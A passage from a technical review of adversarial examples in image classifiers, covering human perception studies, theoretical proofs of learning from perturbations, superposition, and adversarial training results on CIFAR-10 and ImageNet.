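At the smallest budget, people in the cat-and-truck experiment chose the image that matched the attack 52% of the time. A network that wasn't used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. If the trials were divided evenly over the four budgets, people made about 9,300 choices at the smallest one. Guessing that many times would usually give a result within about half a percentage point of 50%, so the two-point difference is unlikely to be luck.

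The effect is statistically reliable but small. If people saw the target on some trials and guessed on the rest, they would reach 52% accuracy by seeing it on only 4% of trials, since half their guesses on the other 96% would also be right. By the same calculation, the network would have to detect it on about 71% of trials. Alternatively, people might never see the target but lean very slightly towards the right answer on every trial. The average accuracy is consistent with either possibility.

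This bias is not enough to show that people recognise the class. A person who recognises a cat can normally name it without a list of answers, and would still choose "cat" if the list also included a fox or a rabbit. The bias appears only when experimenters supply the class name and leave the original object out of the comparison. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single altered images, they made few errors even at a perturbation budget of 16, so the perturbation rarely changed what they thought the picture showed.

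### Perturbations from robust networks

People report a different class when the perturbation comes from an adversarially trained network and is large enough. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared a standard ResNet-50 with three adversarially trained versions. They showed 119 people images from Restricted ImageNet for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among all nine classes, including the original one.

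The tests covered a range of $\ell_2$ budgets, and the main results are for a budget of 30. With untargeted perturbations from a network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original class. With targeted perturbations, people chose the attacker's target about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 11%. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network had very little effect on people's accuracy and did not make them more likely to choose the target. Mixing in a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, didn't work either.

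This is much stronger evidence of visible content than a two-point bias. Participants could always choose the original class, the target was only one of eight wrong answers, and viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the untargeted results. The comparison with the standard network also shows that a large change to the image is not enough unless it is in a direction that people respond to.

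Gaziv and colleagues call 30 a low budget because random noise of that size doesn't disturb human recognition and two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. But it is ten times the budget Ilyas and colleagues used for the same dataset. Spread evenly over an image, a budget of 30 changes each pixel value by about 20 brightness steps, compared with two in the relabelling experiments. At that size, some of these images are no longer adversarial examples in the usual sense, because most people would agree with the adversarial label.

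Robustness doesn't guarantee that a network agrees with people. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted another robust network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) asked people to choose between two classes for images generated from both, and to report whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Similar confidence ratings would be useful in tests of small perturbations, because they could help to distinguish occasional recognition of a class from a slight leaning toward it.

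Three other recent studies address related questions, but none asked people to name the adversarial class of an ordinary small perturbation. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses images near the boundaries between a network's classes to study why people disagree and to steer individual judgments. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) tests models of brain activity with perturbations too small for people to detect, and finds meaningful responses in models built on robust networks but not in those built on standard ones. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether images had been altered at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, a much easier task than seeing which class an alteration points to.

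### What carries over to the relabelling experiments

Only Veerabadran and colleagues, who used untimed comparisons, found an effect on people at the perturbation budgets common in machine-learning research. Their smallest budget was two brightness steps, close to the average change in the relabelled sets of Ilyas and colleagues, and it biased people by about two percentage points. The effect Elsayed and colleagues found required a brief glimpse and a much larger change. The striking results of Gaziv and colleagues required both a large change and a robust network. Most of Zhou and Firestone's images were not small perturbations of photographs.

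Even the two-point bias may overstate what people could see in a relabelled image. Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six networks together and required the perturbations to work even after rotation, scaling and shifting, whereas Ilyas and colleagues attacked a single network with no such requirement. Perturbations tend to look more like their targets when the attack uses several networks, as Elsayed and colleagues informally noticed when they varied the number from one to ten. On this evidence, people could see almost nothing of the target class in the perturbations from which the networks in the relabelling experiments learned to classify natural photographs.

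## Proofs and proposed mechanisms

Several groups have proved theorems about adversarial examples. Some concern why a classifier is vulnerable and others why a new network can learn from relabelled examples, and a proof of one doesn't establish the other. All the theorems cover simple models, either linear classifiers or networks with only two layers of weights.

### When classifier and attacker measure distance differently

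Ilyas and colleagues backed up their experiments with a model of two classes, $y = \pm 1$, whose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_*,\ \Sigma_*)$$

The learner estimates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ (the features' variances and correlations) by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the data most probable. It then predicts the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ amounts to measuring each feature in standard deviations. The attacker, however, is limited by ordinary $\ell_2$ distance. If a feature varies very little, a very small step in $\ell_2$ distance is large when measured in standard deviations, so it can strongly affect the classifier.

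In an invented example, one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another, uncorrelated with it, has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. The two separate the classes equally well, but the classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can cancel all of the low-variance feature's mean but only a tenth of the other's.

Ilyas and colleagues then let the learner fit the data under attack. The best attack on the likelihood moves each point further from its class mean, by the largest factor in the directions with the least variance. The learner therefore sees inflated variances and fits those. It still learns the true mean, but its covariance becomes

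$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma_* + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_* + \tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. With a tiny budget, $\lambda$ is huge and $\Sigma_r$ is just $\Sigma_*$. With a larger one, $\Sigma_r$ moves towards the identity, which is the attacker's way of measuring distance. The result holds for small budgets and for a slightly relaxed attacker, who only has to keep to the budget on average. The relaxation becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows.

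In the two-feature example, a budget of about 0.08 gives $\lambda = 70$. The small variance roughly triples, from 0.01 to 0.032, while the large one rises only from 1 to 1.03. The fragile feature's weight drops from 10 times the other feature's to 3.2 times. Clean accuracy falls from 92% to 90%, and robust accuracy rises from 80% to 84%.

A related theorem says how much the attack hurts a learner that ignored it. For an attacker who pays a penalty $C$ for distance instead of facing a hard limit, the loss rises by

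$$\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I + (C\,\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\right)^2\right] - d$$

in $d$ dimensions. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when all the variances are equal. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability arises exactly from the mismatch between the two distances.

I think "exactly" is too strong, because the expression stays positive even when the variances are equal. It also doesn't contain $\mu_*$, so a direction with tiny variance would raise this loss as much as a useful fragile feature, even if cats and dogs don't differ in that direction and the classifier therefore gives it no weight. The theorem measures how fragile the likelihood is, and the link to useful features has to come from the classifier's weights, as in the two-feature example.

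The model helps explain why the perturbations that robust networks produce are recognisable. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over class means, robust training brings the direction of the classifier's gradient closer to that of the line joining the two means. In the example, the cosine between the gradient and that line rises from 0.20 to 0.39. A perturbation that attacks the robust classifier therefore looks more like the difference between an average cat and an average dog.

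### Relabelled examples with nearly orthogonal images

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, were the first to prove that a network can learn from relabelled examples. They consider two classes and a network with one hidden layer, trained indefinitely with infinitely small gradient steps. Their main assumption is that the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product $\langle x_n, x_k\rangle$ of any two is close to zero.

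For this case Frei and colleagues had shown in 2023 that the trained network has a linear decision boundary. Its prediction for an image $z$ is the sign of

$$f(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n\,y_n\,\langle x_n, z\rangle$$

The network compares $z$ with every training image, counting similarity to cats as positive and similarity to dogs as negative. The coefficients $\lambda_n$ are positive and lie within known limits, so every training image contributes to the result.

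The attack that raises this sum fastest follows its gradient. For a target label $t_n = \pm1$ and an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$, the perturbation is

$$\eta_n = \varepsilon\,t_n\,\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\left\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\right\|}$$

So the perturbation towards "cat" is a weighted sum of all the training cats minus a weighted sum of all the training dogs.

Now train a new network on the perturbed images with labels $t_n$. If these images are still nearly orthogonal, the result of Frei and colleagues applies again, with new coefficients $\lambda'_n$. The label $t_n$ appears once in the perturbation and once as the training label, and $t_n \cdot t_n = 1$, so all the perturbations add up in the same direction. After rescaling, the new network's boundary is

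$$f_{\text{new}}(z) = \frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n\langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n} + \varepsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\left\|\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\right\|}$$

The left-hand term comes from the mislabelled images, and the right-hand term is the old network's boundary. If the targets are random, the images' contributions mostly cancel. For an image weakly similar to all the training images, the left-hand term is at most of order $d/N$ and the right-hand term is of order $d/\sqrt N$, so the old boundary dominates when there are enough training images.

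Kumano and colleagues prove that, as $N$ and $d$ grow, the two networks give such an image the same label with probability of at least 99.99%. The result also requires that the training images' contributions to $f(z)$ don't largely cancel. The guarantee fails if $z$ closely resembles a few training images and has little overall similarity to the rest, because the wrong labels of those few images can then determine the prediction.

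The fixed rule is a different matter. With two classes it means $t_n = -y_n$, and the pictures then pull consistently the wrong way. Suppose the images are exactly orthogonal and all have length $R$. The formula above reduces to the old boundary multiplied by a constant proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{R\sqrt N} - \frac1N$$

This is positive only if $\varepsilon > R/\sqrt N$. But the theorem's conditions, which keep the perturbed images nearly orthogonal, require a smaller $\varepsilon$. The new network would therefore contradict the old one everywhere within the theorem's range. Kumano and colleagues cover flipped labels only by also assuming that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features. The theorem explains the random-target result but not the fixed-rule one, which is the stronger evidence.

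### Perturbations added to noise

Even with random target labels, the natural images remain in the training set as a nuisance. Kumano and colleagues remove them by adding the perturbations to uniform random noise instead. With enough dimensions and enough noise images, a network trained on this data assigns any given input the same label as the original network with probability at least 99.99%. It can also classify all of the original network's training images, although it was trained on no natural images.

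They tested this on synthetic data with 10,000 dimensions. A network trained on 10,000 perturbed noise images classified the original data with 99% accuracy, compared with 50% for a network trained on noise alone. With only 100 noise images, accuracy was 65%. The theorem requires $d$ to exceed the square of the number of noise images, so the effect evidently holds well outside the range the theorem covers.

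However, the "natural" data in this test was itself random, with random labels. As in Wallace's experiment with randomly labelled points, the new network could only recover what the old one had memorised. Likewise, the theorem guarantees that the new network agrees with the old one, so it implies accuracy on natural photographs only to the extent that the old network was accurate.

The noise version worked less well on real datasets. With $\ell_2$ perturbations, accuracy was 27.9% on handwritten digits, 30.2% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 10.2% on CIFAR-10. Guessing gives 10% on each. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for a network to learn features that carry over. Perturbations of natural images worked much better on CIFAR-10, where even changes to a few pixels gave 54.9% with random targets.

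The orthogonality condition is very demanding. Vectors that satisfy it must be linearly independent, so the number of training images ($N$) can't exceed the number of pixel values in an image ($d$). In CIFAR-10, $N$ is about 16 times $d$. The condition also limits the perturbation budget to the order of $\sqrt{d/N}$, whereas budgets used in practice grow as $\sqrt d$ and don't shrink as the dataset gets bigger.

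### Wide networks and any data

A second paper by the same three researchers, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), removes the restriction on the data but requires a very wide network. The table compares the assumptions.

| | Orthogonal-image theory | Wide-network theory |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Nearly orthogonal | Any |
| Hidden units | Any number | At least of order $d^2$, more for longer training |
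| Activation | Leaky ReLU, no biases | ReLU or leaky ReLU, biases allowed |
| Training time | Unlimited | Any |
| Attack | On the linear boundary | One ordinary gradient step |
| Budget | Of order $\sqrt{d/N}$ | Any |

The proof relies on "lazy training", the observation that the individual weights of a very wide network hardly change during training. For the linear loss in the worked example, the proof goes roughly as follows.

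1. With $m$ hidden units, each unit's output weight is of order $1/\sqrt m$. Training for a time $T$ therefore changes the input to any hidden unit by at most about $dT/\sqrt m$.
2. If $m$ is large enough, almost no unit switches between active and inactive. Each unit keeps the slope it had at random initialisation.
3. With fixed slopes, training adds multiples of the training images to the hidden weights. The gradient with respect to the pixels is then a weighted sum of those images, plus a remainder from the initial weights.
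4. The new network trains on these perturbations, and again the two copies of the target label cancel.

Step 3 gives the direction of the perturbation for image $x_n$, up to its sign:

$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\Phi(x_n, x_k)\,x_k + \xi_n$$

Here $\Phi(x_n,x_k)$ is the average product of a random hidden unit's slopes at the two images, so similar images get more weight. The length of the remainder $\xi_n$ stays roughly constant, while the sum can grow in proportion to $T\sqrt d$. Longer training and more dimensions should therefore bring the perturbation closer to a pure mixture of training data. In principle, a single perturbation can contain information about the whole training set.

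The central theorem compares two functions. If the new network trains on the perturbations $r_n$ alone, these are

$$\hat f(z) = \frac1N\sum_n y_n\Phi(x_n,z)\langle x_n,z\rangle$$

$$\hat g(z) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_n \Phi(r_n,z)\sum_k y_k\Phi(x_n,x_k)\langle x_k,z\rangle$$

The functions $\hat f(z)$ and $\hat g(z)$ approximate the predictions of the old and new networks on an input $z$, up to positive constant factors. Both compare $z$ with the training images but weight the comparisons differently. Kumano and colleagues prove that, with random targets, the networks agree on $z$ with high probability if $\hat f(z)$ and $\hat g(z)$ have the same sign and both are far enough from zero to outweigh the approximation errors.

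The networks thus agree easily when most comparisons point the same way, with $z$ similar to most of the cats and dissimilar to most of the dogs. If about half of the comparisons point each way, the sign depends on the weights, and the networks may disagree. The theorem also doesn't guarantee agreement close to either boundary. More dimensions always help, but a larger budget, more images or longer training helps only up to a point, because part of the error doesn't depend on them. When the perturbations are added to natural images, the mislabelled images introduce another error, which takes more images to average out.

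A small experiment used two Gaussian classes with means of $0.3$ and $-0.3$ in every coordinate. A network trained only on perturbations came closer to the original network's accuracy as the dimension rose from 10 to 100, and about 100 hidden units were enough, far fewer than the theorem requires. The effect of dimension is harder to interpret because the task itself gets easier, with the best possible accuracy rising from 83% at 10 dimensions to 99.9% at 100.

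For CIFAR-10, $d^2$ is over nine million hidden units, before accounting for constants or training time. Kumano and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework covers only low-level features, meaning the training images themselves. A weighted sum of cat photographs minus dog photographs should look like a soft blur, but perturbations made against standard deep networks look like static. The proof shows how a gradient can come to contain information about the training data, but deep networks must encode that information in some other form.

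### How adversarial training changes which features grow

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) define data with both robust and fragile features and follow each kind through training. The two theories above don't make this distinction.

Each input consists of patches. A few patches contain a robust feature of the class with strength $\alpha$, and many contain a fragile one with a much smaller strength $\beta$. Li and Li intend this to resemble a photograph where a cat's ears fill one or two patches and faint texture fills the rest. All the features are orthogonal, and every patch also has Gaussian noise. The attacker's budget is at least about $\beta$ but much smaller than $\alpha$.

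The learner is a small convolutional network. For each class, let $A$ be the weight it has learned on the robust feature and $B$ its weight on the fragile one. Early in standard training, each step increases them by amounts proportional to

$$A^{q-1}\sum_{\text{robust}}\alpha^q \qquad\text{and}\qquad B^{q-1}\sum_{\text{fragile}}\beta^q$$

where $q$ is a constant from the activation function, set to 3. In Li and Li's simulation, one patch has strength 2 and fifteen have strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. The fragile weight grows faster, and the power of $B$ makes its lead widen. Once the network classifies the training data well by means of $B$, the loss is almost flat and $A$ stops growing while it is still small.

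One proof shows that standard training ends with nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. The attack in the proof replaces the fragile feature of the true class with that of another class. It doesn't depend on the trained network's weights, which would explain why such attacks transfer.

Adversarial training multiplies each growth term by $(1-s)^q$, where $s$ is the fraction of the feature that the attack removes. It has two phases.

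- At the start the weights are small, so the network's gradient is small and a one-step attack moves the input very little. The fragile weight grows as it does in standard training.
- Once $B$ is large enough, the attack removes the fragile feature entirely. Then $s = 1$ and $B$ stops growing. The attack can remove only part of the robust feature, so $A$ continues to grow and eventually overtakes $B$.

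In the simulation, the attack has a budget of 1.2, so it can remove at most 60% of a robust feature of strength 2. This slows the feature's growth to about a sixteenth but doesn't stop it. Clean accuracy was perfect early on, but robust accuracy stayed at zero until around epoch 150, when it began to rise.

Li and Li found a similar pattern on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and house numbers by tracking accuracy on images rebuilt from standard and robust networks. Standard training mainly improved accuracy on the non-robust images, and adversarial training shifted the gains towards the robust ones. But rebuilt images don't cleanly separate robust from non-robust features, since Crawford and colleagues found that non-robust features returned in networks trained on a robust set.

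This data model also suggests why the fixed rule can work. Li and Li don't analyse relabelling, but their attack turns the many fragile patches of a dog into fragile patches of a cat and leaves the few robust ones unchanged. If the image is then labelled "cat", the same competition between features should favour the fragile patches, and the new network would learn the right fragile feature for cats. The orthogonal-image theory has no such competition, so it fails on this case.

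The proof's weakness is that its assumptions largely determine the result. The fragile features outweigh the robust ones because the model is defined so that their combined strength is greater, an assumption nobody derived from photographs. The robust features alone are enough for nearly perfect clean accuracy, so adversarial training does not reduce it in this model, although it does in most real networks. The proof also covers only a one-step attack.

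### Superposition

The proofs so far locate vulnerability in the data or in the course of training. Another proposal locates it in how a network stores what it has learned. Suppose a layer has $d$ dimensions and represents each feature as a direction $v_j$ in that space. If there are more than $d$ features, the directions can't all be orthogonal. A network can still manage if few features are active at once, and researchers call this arrangement superposition. ("Feature" here means something the network represents internally, not any function of the image.)

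If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and the directions have length 1, reading out feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,\langle v_j, v_i\rangle$$

The sum is interference from the other features, and it's usually small on natural inputs. But suppose 100 other features each have an inner product of 0.1 with $v_j$, and an attacker can raise every feature by 0.1. Raising feature $j$ itself adds 0.1 to its readout, while raising the other 100 adds 1 through interference.

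Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on an artificial task. Each number in the input is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The researchers can therefore recompute the true class after an attack instead of assuming that a small change preserves it. A linear network compresses the evidence for $k$ classes into a layer of $m$ dimensions.

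When $m < k$, attacks succeeded by changing the evidence for seemingly irrelevant classes. The network learned orthogonal directions when $m = k$, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Robust accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added classes while keeping $m$ fixed. When they forced one class to stay orthogonal to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs. These interventions are good evidence that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability.

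They also report that PGD perturbations closely matched the theoretically best ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This result is less informative, because the best perturbation in a linear network is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows gradients.

In the transfer experiment, networks with different random seeds arranged the class directions differently when the inputs were independent, and attacks transferred only 5% of the time. The rate was 33% when certain pairs of inputs tended to be active together. A strong circular pattern of correlations made every network arrange the directions in nearly the same way, and the rate rose to 98%.

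The evidence is less clear for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and compared each attack's effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. With 2 dimensions, two numbers determine all ten class scores, so a high correlation partly follows from the setup. Without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under weak weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.79 under strong weight decay, which compressed the representation from about 29 effective dimensions to 6. Interference in the output layer therefore seems to explain little about an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, although earlier layers may hold many more features than dimensions.

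Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects adversarial vulnerability and whether adversarial training affects superposition. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them, and the attack is designed to increase the reconstruction error. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, apart from one dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one pair of models they compared closely, the non-robust model had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

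For ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features, and found that these worked better on more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition. But Ilyas and colleagues would also predict this result, because if adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, it has fewer features to store. Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images in the last stage of the network, while one-step attacks activated hardly any more.

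### Does interference compete with the feature account?

Superposition can act as a separate cause. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, a network with enough dimensions had no adversarial examples, so the vulnerability came from compression and was not an unavoidable result of the data. Vulnerability can also occur without superposition. The linear worked example stores nothing in superposition, but its standard classifier is still easy to attack because it relies on a thousand weak features, and more dimensions would not help it. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and present it as a complement to other explanations. The title of Gorton and Lewis's paper suggests a stronger claim than their evidence supports, and their discussion allows for other causes.

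A network can also implement a useful non-robust feature through interference. A class score that contains interference fits Ilyas and colleagues' definition of such a feature, because it predicts the class on natural images and a small perturbation can reverse it.

The two accounts might differ on relabelling. Gorton and Lewis suggest that new networks learn from adversarial examples because the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. It isn't obvious that this explanation works, because if an attack towards "cat" mainly activates unrelated features that happen to overlap with "cat" in one network, a new network should learn to associate those unrelated features with "cat".

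A small calculation suggests that the errors can average out. In a model with seven class directions spaced evenly around a circle, an attack that pushes one class towards its neighbour under an $\ell_2$ budget raises the evidence for the class just beyond the target more than twice as much as the evidence for the target. A single perturbation is therefore mostly evidence for classes other than its target. But averaged over all possible source classes, perturbations towards a given class raise the evidence for that class the most. A learner that averages over many relabelled examples would recover the original network's class directions, including the interference between them, and these directions work on natural data.

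This average is useful on natural photographs only if the overlaps don't outweigh the real evidence. According to the transfer results, an individual attack will fool other networks only if their arrangement is similar. Interference should produce the shared fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe when the data determine the arrangement, and adversarial bugs like Nakkiran's when they don't. Running the relabelling experiment on both kinds of network would test this directly.

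None of these theorems implies that a person could recognise the class features in a perturbation. Kumano and colleagues count a perturbation as having class features if it is a suitable sum of training images, and their proof does not consider human perception. Li and Li compare their robust features to ears and noses to motivate their data model, but they do not derive this resemblance. If anything, superposition predicts that people would not see the features, since a perturbation spread thinly over many unrelated features would look like noise even if a network could learn from it.

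## Adversarial training with natural labels

When Fowl and colleagues trained a network on a fixed set of perturbed photographs with natural labels, it classified only 6.3% of clean test images correctly. Adversarial training uses the same labels and the same kind of perturbation, but it computes new perturbations as the network changes. The resulting networks keep most of their accuracy on clean images and resist many attacks.

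A network trained on the fixed set can treat the faint cat signal in an altered airplane as evidence for airplanes. This stops working in adversarial training, because the next attack removes or reverses any fragile signal that the network has begun to associate with airplanes. As in the linear example, the weight on that signal moves back towards zero, and the network comes to rely on features that the attacker can't reverse within the budget.

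### One training step

Crawford and colleagues used a typical recipe for CIFAR-10. Its budget is 8/255, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 brightness steps.

1. Take a batch of training photographs with their natural labels, and apply the usual random flips and crops.
2. Run seven steps of untargeted PGD against the current network, guided by the natural label. Each step moves every pixel value by a fifth of the budget (1.6 brightness steps).
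3. Compute the loss on the perturbed photographs, again for the natural label, and update the weights once to lower it.
4. Discard the perturbed photographs. The next batch faces an attack on the updated network.

Each of the seven attack steps takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so this recipe takes roughly eight times as long as standard training. Even then, the steps only approximate the worst perturbation within the budget, which the objective requires. Mądry and colleagues describe the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as a one-step attempt at the same maximization. Training with FGSM would be much faster, but it can fail in an unexpected way.

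### When the attack gives away the label

Recomputing the perturbations doesn't help if the attack is so simple that the network can learn to recognise its output. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found this in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* when they applied adversarial training to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on batches of 32 images, replacing 16 in each batch with adversarial versions made against the current network. The table compares two one-step attacks, each used for both training and testing, with perturbation budgets in brightness steps.

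| Attack | Clean | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, guided by the natural label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

With FGSM, the network did about 10 to 12 points better on attacked images than on clean ones. A competent attacker could never have this effect, since leaving the images alone would do more damage. Kurakin and colleagues call the cause *label leaking*. FGSM uses the natural label to compute the perturbation, and its single step changes the image in such a simple, predictable way that the network can learn to predict the label from the perturbation instead of the picture. Yu and colleagues later found a similar shortcut in fixed poisons, but label leaking persists even though the attack is recomputed at every training step.

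They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the natural label but misclassifies one made without it. They found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images for an older handwritten-digit classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues. These were too few to raise accuracy on adversarial examples above accuracy on clean images, which explains why nobody had noticed them.

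The remedy is to change the label that guides the attack and keep the natural label for training. Kurakin and colleagues recommend attacking towards a random class or the class that the network considers least likely. For testing, they also suggest guiding the attack with the network's own prediction instead of the natural label. This did not work well in training, where a network scored 42.0% under FGSM with a budget of 4 after 90,000 steps, compared with 39.0% for a network without adversarial training. Networks trained with random targets scored 75.4%, and those trained with least likely targets scored 75.1%.

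Leaking also disappeared when the attack took many small steps, presumably because this makes the perturbations more varied. This is why the seven-step recipe can use the natural label to guide the attack.

However, stopping the leak did not make one-step training a good defence. The network trained on least likely targets scored 74.0% against the one-step attack with a budget of 4, but a similarly trained network scored only 7.5% when the attack took several steps, compared with 5.5% for a standard network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks but found no benefit on ImageNet, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues then got multi-step training to work on CIFAR-10. So the attack used in training has to be strong as well as up to date.

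### Training on data that someone has already poisoned

A defender who receives a poisoned training set can still use adversarial training on it, and there is a simple argument for why this should work. Suppose a poisoner has moved each photograph $x$ to $x'$, at a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, and left the natural label $y$ in place. The defender doesn't know $x$, but it must lie within $\varepsilon$ of $x'$. The worst loss anywhere in that region is therefore at least as large as the loss on the original photograph:

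$$L(\theta, x, y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x'+\delta, y)$$

Averaged over the data, the right-hand side is the adversarial training objective on the poisoned set, and the left-hand side is the standard objective on the originals. Reducing the adversarial objective therefore lowers an upper bound on the standard one. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Better Safe Than Sorry* for any poisoned distribution in an $\infty$-Wasserstein ball around the original one, meaning any distribution a poisoner can reach without moving an example further than a set distance. They report that adversarial training recovers most of the accuracy lost to such poisons, and they attribute the recovery to the network relying less on non-robust features.

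This agrees with the 83.0% that Fowl and colleagues obtained from adversarial training on their class-targeted poison. Most of the remaining gap to the 94.6% obtained with clean training data may be unrelated to the poison. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (Zhou and Pei, 2025) reports 83.9% for a ResNet-18 after ordinary adversarial training on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. The training recipes may differ, but the similar figures suggest that little of the poison's effect survived.

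The guarantee holds only if the defender's budget is at least as large as the poisoner's. It is useful only if training makes the worst-case loss small, and PGD can miss the worst perturbation.

The natural label matters here too. If the altered airplane were labeled "cat", the same inequality would apply to the loss for "cat", and lowering that loss would teach the network to call the original airplane a cat. With such labels, a network can still learn from the perturbation in standard training, but adversarial training prevents this, so the network would have little left to associate with the wrong label except the visible airplane.

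### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Crawford and colleagues used the same optimizer, augmentation and number of epochs for their standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, so the two are well matched for comparison. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.1% to 87.8%, roughly doubling the error rate on clean images.

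The protection doesn't extend far beyond the training budget. At 16/255, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell to 14.2%.

These figures come from targeted PGD alone, and a stronger attack would probably lower them. On the RobustBench leaderboard, another adversarially trained ResNet-50 has almost the same clean accuracy, 87.0%, but scores 49.3% under AutoAttack, about 12 points below the figure from Crawford and colleagues. These are different networks, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the choice of attack matters.

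### The best results so far

RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced, which is sometimes below the AutoAttack figure. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 as of April 2026. The numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic network.

| Network | Additional training images | Clean | Robust |
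|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, standard training | None | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Extra data | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-152 with WideResNet-70-16 | Extra data, including 50 million synthetic | 95.2% | 69.7% |

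The top-ranked model, WideResNet-94-16, was trained with 6,000 synthetic images for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, a WideResNet-70-16 ranks first on RobustBench, with 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy. It was trained with 50 million synthetic images.

Progress has therefore required a great deal of computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) attributes recent records on CIFAR-10 to 50 million additional images and those on ImageNet to larger architectures. Even the best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about a quarter of test images after changes that people would barely notice.

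### Is the loss unavoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some of the cost may come from the data itself. Let $p$ be the probability that the strong feature in their toy distribution gives the right class (95% in their example). If the attacker's budget is at least twice the mean of a weak feature, they prove that

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{clean error rate}$$

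The reason lies in inputs where the strong feature points to one class and the weak features to the other. When $p$ is 95%, about 5% of natural inputs are like this, and the weak features together are almost always right on them. An attacker can reverse the weak features on every input, which creates the same conflict on 95% of inputs, but with the strong feature being right.

The classifier can't distinguish natural conflicts from those an attacker creates. If it predicts from the strong feature in a share $q$ of conflicts, it gets about $0.05q$ of clean inputs wrong and about $0.95q$ of attacked inputs right. Robust accuracy can therefore be at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can't exceed 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can't exceed 76%. If it always uses the strong feature, both accuracies are 95%.

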